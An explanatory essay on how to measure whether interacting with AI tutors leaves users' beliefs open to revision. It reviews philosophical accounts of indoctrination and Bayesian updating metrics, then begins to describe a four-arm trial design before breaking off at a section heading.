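# Measuring whether AI interaction leaves users' beliefs open to revision

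## The outcome test of indoctrination

Philosophers of education use the word "indoctrination" for teaching that passes on beliefs in the wrong way, and they have argued for decades about what makes it wrong. According to one view, the outcome test, teaching is indoctrination if it produces closed-minded belief, meaning a belief whose holder is unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons against it. The teacher's aims, methods and subject matter do not affect whether it counts as indoctrination. Defenders of this view had schools, churches and political movements in mind, but the test does not require the teacher to be a person, and many people now learn from AI systems or change their minds after talking to one.

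Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to reply to whatever a user types. An AI tutor is one set up to teach by explaining, asking questions and correcting mistakes. Imagine two AI tutors whose students earn the same marks on the same lesson. Some weeks later, all the students read a strong argument against something they learned. One tutor's students shift their view about as far as the argument deserves, while the other's hardly shift at all. The two groups differ in openness to revision, the ability and willingness to change a belief in proportion to the strength of new reasons, and their marks didn't measure this. Measuring it requires an account of what a closed mind is, and philosophers have offered several.

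### Four criteria, and the case for outcome

Lang (2007) recounts in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* that educators treated "indoctrination" as a synonym for education until a decade or two into the twentieth century. Philosophers have since proposed four criteria for indoctrination in its newer, negative sense. Ivan Snook chose intention, and held that a teacher indoctrinates by wanting pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. Others chose method, such as appealing to an absolute authority or ignoring critical questions. Antony Flew stressed content, and held that indoctrination implants doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true. The fourth criterion is outcome, meaning how the learner holds the belief as a result of the teaching.

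There are counterexamples to the first three criteria. In a review of the method criterion, Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, notes that teachers drill children in the multiplication tables without giving reasons, which few people would call indoctrination. Beddor (2023), in *What Is Indoctrination?*, challenges the content criterion by imagining a Darwinist re-education centre where inmates must recite *The Origin of Species* and are punished for voicing doubts. After two years they come out fervent believers in a well-supported scientific theory. Against the intention criterion, Beddor describes Mark, a Marxist who sincerely tries to teach political philosophy fairly but portrays rival views unfavourably and gently mocks students who defend them. Mark may well indoctrinate his class without meaning to. The intention criterion is even harder to apply to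 an AI tutor, because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything, and its developers may want only that students learn.

### What closes a mind

Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena set out an influential version of the outcome view in a 2009 handbook chapter, which Siegel (2009) quotes at length in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*. On their definition, a person holds a belief closed-mindedly if "excessive emotional attachment" to its truth makes her unable or unwilling to give due regard to the available reasons for a contrary belief. The belief has become part of her sense of who she is and why her life matters, so a close look at the evidence against it threatens her identity.

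An indoctrinated person may study evidence closely to win converts and expose opponents' errors, and still keep her belief whatever she finds. Indoctrinators often supply the arguments. In the short primer *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) quotes Callan and Arena on religious and political instruction that includes stock rebuttals of heresy. A student's fluent arguments for what an AI tutor taught are therefore not evidence that the tutor left the belief open. Researchers have to check whether the belief persists despite good reasons against it, and also look for signs that giving it up would be painful.

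Siegel doubts that the emotional clause belongs in the definition, because minds can close in other ways. This matters for AI tutors because a student may gather from a confident tutor that a question is settled and decline to look at objections, without feeling anything in particular about it. *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-Minded* similarly separates behaviour from motive in arrogance, a related vice. It rejects the idea that arrogance is just overconfident belief that resists challenge, and identifies it with the distracting influence of the ego. If emotional attachment is part of closed-mindedness, a trial has to measure it separately, because resistance alone does not show whether a person is emotionally attached to a belief.

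"Unable" and "unwilling" also describe different failures. Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, and dogmatism as the kind that involves unwillingness to engage with alternatives to a belief already held. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* describes a man who thinks poor Americans are simply lazy and who would gladly consider other explanations, but whose indoctrination has left him unaware of them. An AI tutor could leave a learner in the same position by never mentioning a rival view. The learner may weigh that view well once a researcher presents it, so the researcher would detect the problem only by first asking him what the alternatives are.

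Siegel instead locates the fault in a "non-evidential style of belief". People with an evidential style tend to seek reasons and base their beliefs on them. People with a non-evidential style hold beliefs that have become detached from evidence, and closed-mindedness is one way that can happen. Siegel points out that Callan and Arena rely on the same idea when they write of an "illicit breach" between conviction and the assessment of evidence. They reply that credulity and intellectual laziness also detach belief from evidence, and that a teacher who makes students credulous or lazy has wronged them in some way other than closing their minds. Siegel grants that these are different vices but would still call the students indoctrinated, mainly because this ties indoctrination to critical thinking and gives a more unified theory of education. He concedes that "one could go either way". A researcher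 who follows him has to check both whether the learner can say what supports her belief and whether her confidence depends on the quality of the reasons she meets.

Both sides draw on William Hare, whose *Open-mindedness and Education* (1979) defines an open-minded person as one who is willing and able to revise his beliefs. Siegel uses this definition to show that an open-minded person can give reasons full attention and still weigh them badly. Hare's example is someone who argues fallaciously from "if p then q" and "q" to "p". For instance, he might conclude that it rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet, though a burst pipe would also wet it. If he withdraws the argument once somebody shows him the flaw, he is still open-minded. Siegel concludes that open-mindedness is necessary for critical thinking but not sufficient. Hare answered in correspondence that open-mindedness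 requires at least minimal competence in assessing reasons. Siegel replies that someone could meet a minimal standard and remain a poor thinker.

This complicates any test that offers people evidence and records whether they change their minds. A learner who keeps a belief may have refused to consider the evidence or failed to understand it. If the closing tutor's students are also worse at reading graphs, a challenge built on a graph will make them look more closed-minded than they are. Hare's example suggests explaining plainly why the new evidence counts against the belief, checking that the learner has understood, and only then recording whether the belief changes. Keeping the belief can also be rational, for instance when the new evidence is weak.

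*Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) defines indoctrination as instilling closed-minded belief through "epistemically insulating content" that the learner absorbs. Such content includes a proviso that seriously considering the alternatives is morally or intellectually reprehensible, for example "No decent person doubts this" or "only cranks still ask". The definition covers any subject matter, so it applies to liberal democratic beliefs as much as to fascist or fundamentalist ones. Indoctrinated people need not be stupid. *The philosophy of indoctrination and how to fix it*, Big Think's popular account of Ranalli's view, describes people who may have read every book on the topic and have learned to treat doubt as a danger.

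Ranalli's later book, *The Philosophy of Indoctrination* (2025), counts technological systems among the possible sources of indoctrination, alongside institutions, ideologies and individuals, and adds that closure can come about by accident or by design. It also holds that indoctrination is always harmful, even when the belief is true, because it fails to respect people as thinkers. This is a firmer position than the primer's, which raised the possibility that some dogmatism is harmless, as when a child accepts that the Earth is round and never hears the flat-earthers' case.

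On Ranalli's account, the researcher should examine the lesson as well as test the learner. This is easier with an AI tutor than with a schoolteacher, because the software can keep a full transcript. In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) conjecture that inflexible belief comes from discouraging critical questions, presenting belief as loyalty to a group, prejudging who is credible, attaching pride to acceptance and shame to rejection, and repeating a claim far more often than learning it requires. A researcher could look for these practices in the transcript. Finding many of them would be grounds for suspicion, but it would not replace a test of the learner, who may have ignored them all.

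### A learner who divides the accounts

Suppose Maya spends an hour with an AI tutor and comes away believing that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. The tutor's answers came so easily that she stopped weighing them, and her only reason for the belief is that the tutor told her. The belief doesn't affect the rest of her life, and the tutor never disparaged doubters. When a friend says that volcanoes killed the dinosaurs, Maya agrees. The next day, a website about alien visitors persuades her just as easily.

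Her fault is credulity, since she changes a belief whenever someone challenges it, however weak the challenge. By Hare's definition she is open-minded, because she is willing and able to revise her beliefs. Callan and Arena would say that she has not been indoctrinated, and Ranalli would find no insulating content in the lesson, but Siegel would call her indoctrinated if the tutoring made her credulous. A researcher who gave her one strong objection and recorded a large change of mind would score her as very open-minded. The researcher would also need to give her a weak objection to find out that the quality of the reasons made no difference to her.

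In a second version of the lesson, the tutor adds that only cranks still question the asteroid, and Maya, who still does not care about dinosaurs, refuses to read her friend's article. Ranalli would now count her as indoctrinated, and so would Siegel. Callan and Arena's definition, read literally, still would not, because no emotional attachment drives her refusal. A trial need not choose between these accounts in advance if it separately records the factors they rely on: how far the belief moves under strong and under weak objections, how much the learner has at stake, and what the tutor wrote.

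### The charge of partisanship

Some critics doubt that any such criterion is useful, because accusations of indoctrination are so often political. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, distinguishes education, which prepares students for independent thought in pursuit of truth, from indoctrination, which trains them to accept unquestioned ideological tenets. Many of its opponents could accept that definition but apply it to different schools. Ranalli himself regards public accusations of indoctrination as political propaganda that can produce the indoctrination they condemn. Witmer (2023) explains in *What is to be done?* that such accusations can do this by giving people who believe them a ready excuse to dismiss whatever the accused group says. Lang questions the modern concept itself, suggesting that philosophers built it to defend a liberal ideal, the rationally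 autonomous individual, and that it is open to whatever criticisms apply to that ideal.

Pavel (2026), in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk*, criticizes the outcome test in particular. She cites an Idaho teacher who was reprimanded for a classroom sign reading "Everyone is welcome here", and asks what it would mean for second graders to be suitably ready to revise that belief when the school is still developing their capacity for open-minded deliberation. The same lesson may also indoctrinate one student but not another, depending on their family and community. People also apply the test unevenly. Pavel observes that closed-minded attachment to individual liberty would probably raise less suspicion than closed-minded religious devotion. In her view, talk of indoctrination lets people avoid the harder question of what schools ought to teach.

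Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, defends the traditional position that indoctrination is a distinctive vice of teaching. He rejects the objections that indoctrination is impossible, that it is unavoidable and that it is sometimes desirable. Pavel's case is closest to the claim that it is unavoidable.

Measurement can answer only part of Pavel's argument, much of which concerns verdicts on a whole classroom or upbringing, where nobody can say what the students would have been like otherwise. Comparing two AI tutors that teach the same belief to similar adults is a smaller task. The choice of belief may be political, but it is the same for both tutors and so cannot explain a difference between their students. Researchers can guard against applying the test unevenly by repeating the comparison with beliefs favored by opposite political camps. Pavel's argument still has force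 because a score for openness does not settle how open a given belief ought to be. Merry (2005) argues in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs* that an autonomous person need not be open-minded about everything.

### Constraints on any measure

Siegel agrees with Callan and Arena that closed-mindedness comes in degrees, and DiPaolo and Simpson say the same about the process that produces it. A useful measure therefore gives a score on a scale, so that it can detect a tutor that closes minds only a little.

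Closure can also attach to one belief or to many. Callan and Arena distinguish its psychological depth from its breadth, and Raimondi argues that indoctrination instils a defective pattern of responding to reasons, which could affect beliefs well beyond the original lesson. A tutor that causes closure might make a student more resistant to evidence only on the lesson's topic, or on every topic. To find out which, researchers have to challenge some beliefs that the tutor never addressed. Closure can also depend on the setting. Merry describes a grown woman who thinks for herself everywhere except in her elderly parent's home, and a learner might likewise be more deferential inside the tutor's chat window than outside it.

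Siegel notes that people can also overcome their indoctrination with time. A test right after the lesson may therefore detect stubbornness that is gone within a week, so at least one test has to come later.

Finally, the teaching has to cause the uncritical belief. Beddor gives the example of Fred, who takes a palaeontology class in which the teacher reviews the evidence, answers questions and discusses rival hypotheses. Fred ends up dogmatically certain that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, but the teacher has not indoctrinated him, because he is certain of it on the grounds that it is a cool idea. Beddor therefore requires that the teaching lead the person to hold the belief uncritically, and that it do so in a way that systematically tends to have this effect on people. The second requirement concerns a method's effect across many learners, so one student's closed-mindedness cannot show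 that it is met.

Witmer explains why such evidence is scarce in ordinary life. Most people seldom face a serious challenge to their beliefs, so there is little behaviour to observe. When they do, judging whether they responded badly means working through the details of the argument. A dogmatic attitude may also come from parents, friends, the media or temperament rather than from the teaching being studied. Widespread agreement within a group does not help either, since people can agree for good reasons. An experiment can ease these difficulties because the researcher gives every participant the same challenge, fixes its strength beforehand and controls who receives which teaching. But a trial of one tutor with one learner at a time is open to a criticism that *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) makes of earlier outcome accounts, which is that they look only at the indoctrinator and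 the indoctrinated. It proposes studying the wider system of authorities that produce or reinforce closed-mindedness.

### The vocabulary of a trial

Researchers can isolate the effect of the teaching through random assignment, in which chance alone decides which tutor each participant gets. Both groups then contain roughly equal numbers of stubborn people, devout people and people like Fred, and the balance tends to be closer in larger groups. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the tutors are the likely reason. Many trials add a control group, which gets no tutor or a neutral substitute, such as a textbook chapter with the same content. Without a control group, a researcher might learn that one tutor leaves beliefs more open than another, but not whether either leaves them more open than a book does.

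Researchers often ask people to rate their belief in a statement from 0 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true), with 50 meaning they lean neither way. Ratings taken before and after people see new evidence show how they respond to it, which can differ from how open they say they are.

Suppose 100 people learn from each tutor, and both groups finish the lesson with an average rating of 80. Everyone then reads the same strong counter-evidence. The average falls to 60 among the open tutor's students and to 68 among the closing tutor's, so the closing tutor's students moved 8 points less. Whether that difference is large depends on how much individuals vary. An effect size accounts for this variation, usually by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average. If the standard deviation of the changes is 16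 points, the effect size is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium.

Another 200 people would give a slightly different result, and a confidence interval shows how large that uncertainty is. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in 95 of every 100 trials over the long run. With only 20 people per tutor, the same 8-point difference would have an interval from about −2 to 18. Because that range includes zero, the smaller trial could not rule out that the two tutors leave beliefs equally open.

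## Turning openness to revision into a number

The 8-point gap between the two tutors' students is hard to interpret without knowing how far the evidence should have moved them. If the argument was weak, the open tutor's students moved too far when they fell from 80 to 60, and the closing tutor's students responded better. The same evidence should also move people by different numbers of points on a 0-to-100 scale, depending on where they start. Researchers deal with both problems by comparing each person's revised belief with the one they should hold under Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for updating a belief based on how strong the new evidence is.

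### Odds, log-odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 80% has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio (LR), the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a layer of volcanic ash would turn up at 20% of fossil sites if an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and at 80% if one did not. Finding ash at a site then has an LR of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1/4, for the asteroid claim. An LR below 1 counts against a claim, one above 1 counts in its favour, and one of exactly 1 makes no difference.

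To apply the rule, multiply the odds before the evidence by the LR. Someone who is 80% sure about the asteroid goes from odds of 4 to odds of 1, which is a belief of 50%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds, or logit, of a belief are the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% is 0, 80% is about 1.39 and 20% is about −1.39. For a Bayesian, meaning someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly:

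logit(after) = logit(before) + ln(LR)

Evidence of a given strength therefore shifts every Bayesian's log-odds by the same amount, whatever their prior. The table shows three learners who all receive evidence with an LR of 1/4, for which ln(LR) is −1.39.

| Learner | Belief before | Belief after | Fall in points | Change in log-odds | Share of the Bayesian change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 83% | 12 | −1.39 | 1 |
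| Ben | 60% | 27% | 33 | −1.39 | 1 |
| Cara | 60% | 48% | 12 | −0.49 | 0.35 |

Ana and Ben both revised their beliefs by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, although Ben's confidence fell by almost three times as many points as Ana's. Cara's confidence fell by as many points as Ana's, but this was only about a third of the change Bayes' rule prescribed for her. Comparing raw points would make Ana and Cara look equally open to revision, and Ben far more open than either.

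### The Grether regression

In 1980 the economist David Grether published a model that lets people depart from Bayes' rule in two ways. It puts one weight on the earlier belief and another on the new evidence:

logit(after) = a · logit(before) + b · ln(LR)

*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most popular non-Bayesian model for analysing data. Ordinary linear regression can estimate both weights. A Bayesian has a = 1 and b = 1. The weight b, called the update coefficient, is the closest thing to a score for openness. A closed-minded person keeps the old belief whatever the evidence, so b is near 0. Someone with b above 1 over-reacts to the evidence, and someone with b below 0 moves away from it. When a is 1, b is the change in a person's log-odds divided by ln(LR), which is the last column of the table.

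This calculation treats each tutor's average ratings as if they belonged to a single student. If the counter-evidence had an LR of 1/4, a Bayesian's rating would have fallen from 80 to 50. The open tutor's students, who fell to 60, have a b of 0.71, and the closing tutor's students, who fell to 68, have a b of 0.46. But if the LR was 1/2, the same ratings give about 1.4 and 0.9, so the open tutor's students look somewhat credulous and the closing tutor's students are close to Bayesian. The ratio of the two scores is the same in both cases, so researchers who don't know the LR can tell which group moved more, but not which moved by the right amount.

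The weight a matters because people's second answers tend to move towards the middle of the scale for reasons unrelated to the evidence. An unusually high first rating is often partly due to chance, so the next one is likely to be lower, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a student has an a of 0.61 and ignores the evidence completely (b = 0). Her rating still drops from 95% to 86%. A researcher who assumed that a was 1, and that evidence with an LR of 1/4 had caused the drop, would calculate a b of 0.83 instead of 0.

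The remedy is to ask some participants for a second rating without showing them any evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, checked an experiment about political beliefs by repeating it with the evidence hidden, so that any changes in the ratings had to come from chance and regression to the mean. Giving different participants evidence of different strengths also helps. If everyone receives the same LR, ln(LR) is a constant, and the regression cannot separate a response to the evidence from a general drift in the ratings.

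### What people score

*Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017) estimated both weights for 990 Americans. Each participant rated how likely each of two political statements was to be true, for example that median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012. In each of the next four rounds, a computer labeled the statement "true" or "false", and they rated it again. They knew the computer was right three times out of four on average, so the LR was 3 for "true" and 1/3 for "false". Honest ratings gave them the best chance of a small bonus.

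The estimates were 0.61 for a and 0.73 for b. The estimate of b was 1.06 when the computer agreed with a participant's initial belief and 0.59 when it disagreed. Average belief in the income statement, which is true, rose from 57.8% to 73.5%, while a Bayesian would have reached 92.5% after three "true" signals and one "false" one. Democrats and Republicans changed their beliefs in the same direction on every statement. For a trial of AI tutors, 0.59 is the most useful figure because counter-evidence disagrees with what the learner believes. A b of 0.6 among the closing tutor's students would reflect normal human caution. To show that the tutor closed their minds, researchers would have to find a lower b among these students than among the open tutor's students or a control group.

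There is also no single normal value for every task. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports a similar weight on the earlier belief, 0.681, but a weight of 2.196 on the evidence, in a task where people judged an unknown success rate from a run of successes and failures. The strength of the evidence also matters. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths and found that they over-reacted to weak signals and under-reacted to strong ones. People treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. On average, perceived strength was 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76. If strength means the size of ln(LR), the formula gives a b of about 1.3 for an LR of 1.2, 0.8 for an LR of 4 and 0.7 for an LR of 20. Both tutors' students therefore need evidence of the same strength, or a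 difference in b may come from the evidence rather than the tutor.

Credulity is an extreme version of the same pattern. Suppose Maya, the student who gives way to every objection, drops from 80% to 40% however strong the objection is. Her b is 4.4 after a weak objection (LR of 2/3) but 0.78 after a strong one (LR of 1/10). The second value is close to the average in Hill's experiment.

The experiment by Chan and colleagues suggests one way a tutor could lower b without changing anybody's rating. Participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds, and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white. They then received a hint about its colour that was right 60% or 80% of the time. After the long look, which gave them time to count, they were surer of their starting estimate and gave less weight to the hint. Being surer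 should not have mattered, because a Bayesian's average belief after the hint depends only on her average belief before it. Everyone did the quick version first, so practice may account for some of the difference. Still, two students who both say 80% can differ in how sure they are of that figure, and a tutor who makes them surer of it may make them less responsive to new evidence.

### The martingale test

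Researchers often don't know the LR of evidence outside the laboratory. One way around this is to use a consequence of Bayes' rule, which is that a Bayesian's belief after seeing new evidence should, on average, equal her current belief. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. Suppose she is 80% sure of a claim and is about to hear from Hill's computer, which is right three times out of four. There is a 65% chance that it will tell her "true", which would raise her belief to 92%, and a 35% chance that it will tell her "false", which would lower it to 57%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 80%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

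He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure and applied it to language models. They took many questions and fitted a line that predicts the change in belief from the belief at the start:

change in belief = M · (belief before) + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian's score should be close to 0. A positive score means that strong beliefs tend to get stronger, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, and a negative score means that beliefs drift towards the middle.

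They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts of future events, opinions from an online debating forum and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the written reasoning expressed belief in the claim at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The other three came from the conference papers, under a prompt that told the model to stick to its first view. The average score was 0.103 for the forum opinions and 0.037 for the forecasts. A score of 0.1 means that a belief that starts 50 points higher than another gains 5 points on it at each step. Debates between two copies of a model gave less consistent results. On the forecasts, 12 of 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed from zero by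 more than chance could explain. Models with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the score detects a real fault in reasoning.

He and colleagues studied how a model's beliefs change while it reasons by itself, without searching for new evidence. Applying the score to people who meet new evidence requires ratings on many questions before and after they see it, and starting beliefs that are right about as often as the ratings imply. The martingale property concerns the evidence a person expects to see, and an overconfident person expects the wrong evidence. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten claims, only six of which are true, will tend to lose confidence as accurate evidence comes in, however well she reasons.

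The test also fails if the experimenter decides in advance which way the evidence will point. Ana and Ben are both perfect Bayesians who received evidence against the claim. Ana started at 95% and lost 12 points, while Ben started at 60% and lost 33. A line through these two results has a slope of about 0.58, so a group of ideal reasoners would seem far more entrenched than any of the language models. Researchers therefore can't use the Martingale Score on a counter-evidence challenge. It would suit a period in which learners see whatever evidence turns up, or an experiment like Hill's, where chance determines whether each signal is right.

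Even then, the Martingale Score would miss the most closed-minded people. Someone whose beliefs never change gets a perfect score of 0, because their change on every question is 0. Augenblick and colleagues use a related test that compares how much beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief p is p × (1 − p). For a Bayesian, total movement and total loss of uncertainty are equal on average, while the beliefs of someone who under-reacts tend to move too little. Someone whose beliefs never move also passes this test, because both quantities are zero.

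Failing the martingale test does not prove that someone reasons badly. The essay *ideological bayesians* describes people who update correctly on whatever they notice but can't attend to everything. When a public figure makes a comment that is both insightful and aggressive, his fans tend to notice the insight and his critics the aggression, so each side becomes predictably more convinced of what it already thought. An AI tutor could have this effect by training students to ask only certain questions about new evidence. That might be a reason to worry about the tutor, but it would not show that its students refuse to revise their beliefs.

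### Not moving and moving too little

An average b of 0.5 can mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that half the people move the full distance and the rest don't move at all. Suppose two groups start at 80% and meet evidence with an LR of 1/4. In one group, everyone has a b of 0.5 and falls to 67%. In the other, half fall to 50% and half stay at 80%, for an average of 65%. The averages barely differ, even though half of the second group didn't revise their belief at all.

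*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports something close to the second pattern in a reanalysis of data from 240 people who worked with an AI system. Each person did ten trials on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about images, 7,200 trials in all. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right and then rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials, and in 76.4% it changed by less than five points.

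Biswas and colleagues then compared the changes with a Bayesian benchmark. The slope between them, which is interpreted like b but uses probabilities instead of log-odds, was 0.494 across all trials and 0.949 among ratings that changed. On average, people who changed their rating changed it by roughly the right amount, and much of the apparent caution came from ratings that didn't change. Biswas and colleagues call this division between changing and not changing the "belief update gate". They warn against concluding that people are nearly Bayesian when they do change a rating, because the higher slope comes from selecting trials by their result. Excluding unchanged ratings removes the weakest responses, so a higher slope is expected.

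A rating that doesn't change is also ambiguous. The person may have dismissed the evidence, changed her mind too slightly to move the slider, or stopped paying attention. In this experiment the right change was often small. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 80% of the time, and that belief carries as much weight as ten earlier observations, the default in the analysis. One more correct answer should raise it only to 82%, and many people would leave the slider where it was. But small changes can't be the whole explanation, because people whose ratings never moved in 30 trials had seen feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, and their final ratings missed the AI's true accuracy by more (0.295 on average, compared with 0.211).

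Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found a similar split when an AI system argued against people's views and they rated their belief after each of its messages. About half (44 people) ended up only 4 points closer to the AI's side on average. The other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The statistical method divides any data into as many groups as the analyst chooses, so this split does not establish that there are two kinds of people, but it does show that an average can reveal little about individuals.

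Researchers who compare tutors should therefore report two figures alongside the average b: the share of students who moved at all, and the average b among those who did. If every student sees the same evidence and a is 1, multiplying the two gives the overall average. A tutor that makes students refuse to consider objections would mainly reduce the share who move, while one that makes them undervalue objections would mainly reduce the average b among those who move. The evidence also needs to be strong enough that rounding can't explain a zero. With an LR of 1/4, for example, a student who starts at 80% should fall by 30 points.

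### When resistance is rational

The main objection to using b as a measure of openness is that people can have good reasons not to change their beliefs. A student who reads an attack on the asteroid theory from a website that also reports alien visitors should hardly change her mind. Hill makes the general point that any pattern of learning is consistent with Bayes' rule unless researchers measure or assume how probable people think the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. A low b might therefore reflect either a closed mind or a low opinion of the source.

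Tappin and colleagues dealt with this by asking participants how reliable they thought the source was. In their second experiment, about 1,000 Americans received "true" or "false" signals about political statements and were told only that the signals were right more often than not. After each signal, participants estimated the share of signals that were accurate, from 51% to 99%. If someone thinks a source is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false, then for that person a "false" signal has an LR of (1 − r)/r and a "true" signal has an LR of r/(1 − r). In their example, Jane is 70% sure of a statement and receives the signal "true". She should end up at 90% if she thinks the signals are 80% accurate, but at only 74% if she thinks they are 55% accurate.

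The same calculation can clear a student of closed-mindedness. Suppose she is 95% sure about the asteroid, and a source that the researcher considers 80% accurate tells her that the theory is false. The researcher uses an LR of 1/4 and expects her to fall to 83%. She falls only to 94%, which gives a b of about 0.14. But if she thinks the source is only 55% accurate, her LR is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. That LR predicts a fall to 94%, so her b is 1.

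When Tappin and colleagues used each participant's own estimate of how accurate the signals were, beliefs still moved much less than Bayes' rule required, so doubts about the source did not explain the small changes. However, the accuracy scale started at 51%, so participants could not report that they thought the signals were usually wrong.

Because an article or argument has no single accuracy rate, researchers can instead ask the student two questions: how likely this source would be to present this evidence if the asteroid theory were true, and how likely if it were false. The LR as she sees it is the first answer divided by the second, so answers of 60% and 90% give an LR of 2/3. The questions also allow for bias, because if she thinks the source would attack the theory whether or not it were true, she will give the same answer twice and the LR will be 1. The questions take some explaining,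 and a vague answer to either one adds error to b.

Adjusting for perceived reliability can hide the effect of a tutor who closes minds by teaching students to distrust critics. If the closing tutor has told its students that only cranks question the asteroid, they may rate every critic's evidence as worthless, and a b calculated from their ratings will look healthy. Researchers should therefore calculate b twice, once with the LR they set and once with the LR each student perceives. Because students were randomly assigned to tutors, if one group trusts the same source substantially less than the other, the tutors probably caused the difference. Whether that distrust is a fault depends on whether the source deserved it.

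The timing of the accuracy question also matters. Tappin and colleagues asked it after each signal, because a signal can reasonably change someone's opinion of its source. But this also lets people mark a source down because its signal was unwelcome. Asking before the signal prevents that, and asking again afterwards shows how much the signal changed their opinion. Low trust does not guarantee a low b. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, cited by Tappin and colleagues, women who drank a lot of coffee were especially critical of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease, yet substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

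Battaly, in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, argues that closed-mindedness is a virtue in an epistemically hostile environment, one full of falsehoods and obstacles to knowledge. One of her examples is the world of Orwell's *1984*, where the Ministry of Truth lies deliberately. Someone there who knows the truth and refuses to engage with the official version is closed-minded in her sense, and right to be. Similarly, a student's low b in an experiment might come from a habit that protects them online. Researchers can check by including one source with a good record and one with a bad record, and showing students both records. Careful students will discount the bad source and listen to the good one, while closed-minded students will dismiss both.

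Saul Kripke's dogmatism paradox, which Battaly also discusses, makes resistance to evidence seem rational even when the source is excellent. If I know that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, then an asteroid did kill them. Any evidence against a truth is misleading, and I should avoid being misled. So if I know something, I should apparently ignore all evidence against it. Jeremy Fantl has defended a form of dogmatism along these lines. The usual reply, which goes back to Gilbert Harman, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I may know about the asteroid today, but after reading a strong case for volcanoes I may no longer know it, so my earlier knowledge wouldn't justify ignoring that case.

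In Bayesian terms, the paradox applies only to people who are completely certain. A student who is 95% sure allows a 5% chance that the counter-evidence is not misleading, and an LR of 1/4 lowers her confidence to 83%. At 100% the odds are infinite, and multiplying them by any LR above zero leaves them infinite, so a student who follows Bayes' rule never changes her mind. A tutor that left her certain would have closed the belief to revision even though she still updated correctly, and the fault would lie in her certainty.

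The logits of 0% and 100% are infinite, so researchers usually replace these answers with slightly less extreme values before they run the regression. Hill used 1% and 99%, while Tappin and colleagues used 0.5% and 99.5% to calculate their Bayesian benchmark. The choice has a large effect on b. If a student falls from 100% to 95% after evidence with an LR of 1/4, her b is 1.2 with Hill's values and 1.7 with Tappin's. If she stays at 100%, her b is 0 with either, although a Bayesian who was truly certain would stay there too. Researchers should report how many of each tutor's students answered 0 or 100 before the challenge, and calculate b with and without them.

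## Designing a trial that compares AI tutors

The closing tutor's students might have a lower b than the open tutor's for reasons unrelated to how the tutors treated doubt. One tutor could have taught more, kept its students longer or covered different facts. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to build two tutors that differ only in how they treat doubt, and add comparison groups without a tutor.

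### Four arms

Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four groups, or arms. One arm learns from the open tutor and another from the closing tutor. A third reads the same facts as a static text. If its members resist counter-evidence as much as the closing tutor's students do, the resistance probably comes from the topic or the facts rather than from conversation with an AI. The fourth arm chats with an AI for the same length of time about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. These participants also take every test, so their ratings show how far beliefs drift without teaching.

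Both tutors should run on the same language model and have the same interface. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to compare MAIKE, a chatbot that helps students improve their essays by questioning them, with a plainer educational chatbot. The 65 Swiss secondary-school students saw the same buttons in both versions, and nobody told them there were two. But MAIKE typically took 18.3 seconds to reply and the other chatbot 4.1, because MAIKE calls the model several times for each reply. Such a gap could affect learning. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) found that in AI tutoring for a maths exam, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, and more messages with more correct practice and larger gains. A trial can avoid the problem by delaying the faster tutor's replies.

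### What the two tutors do differently

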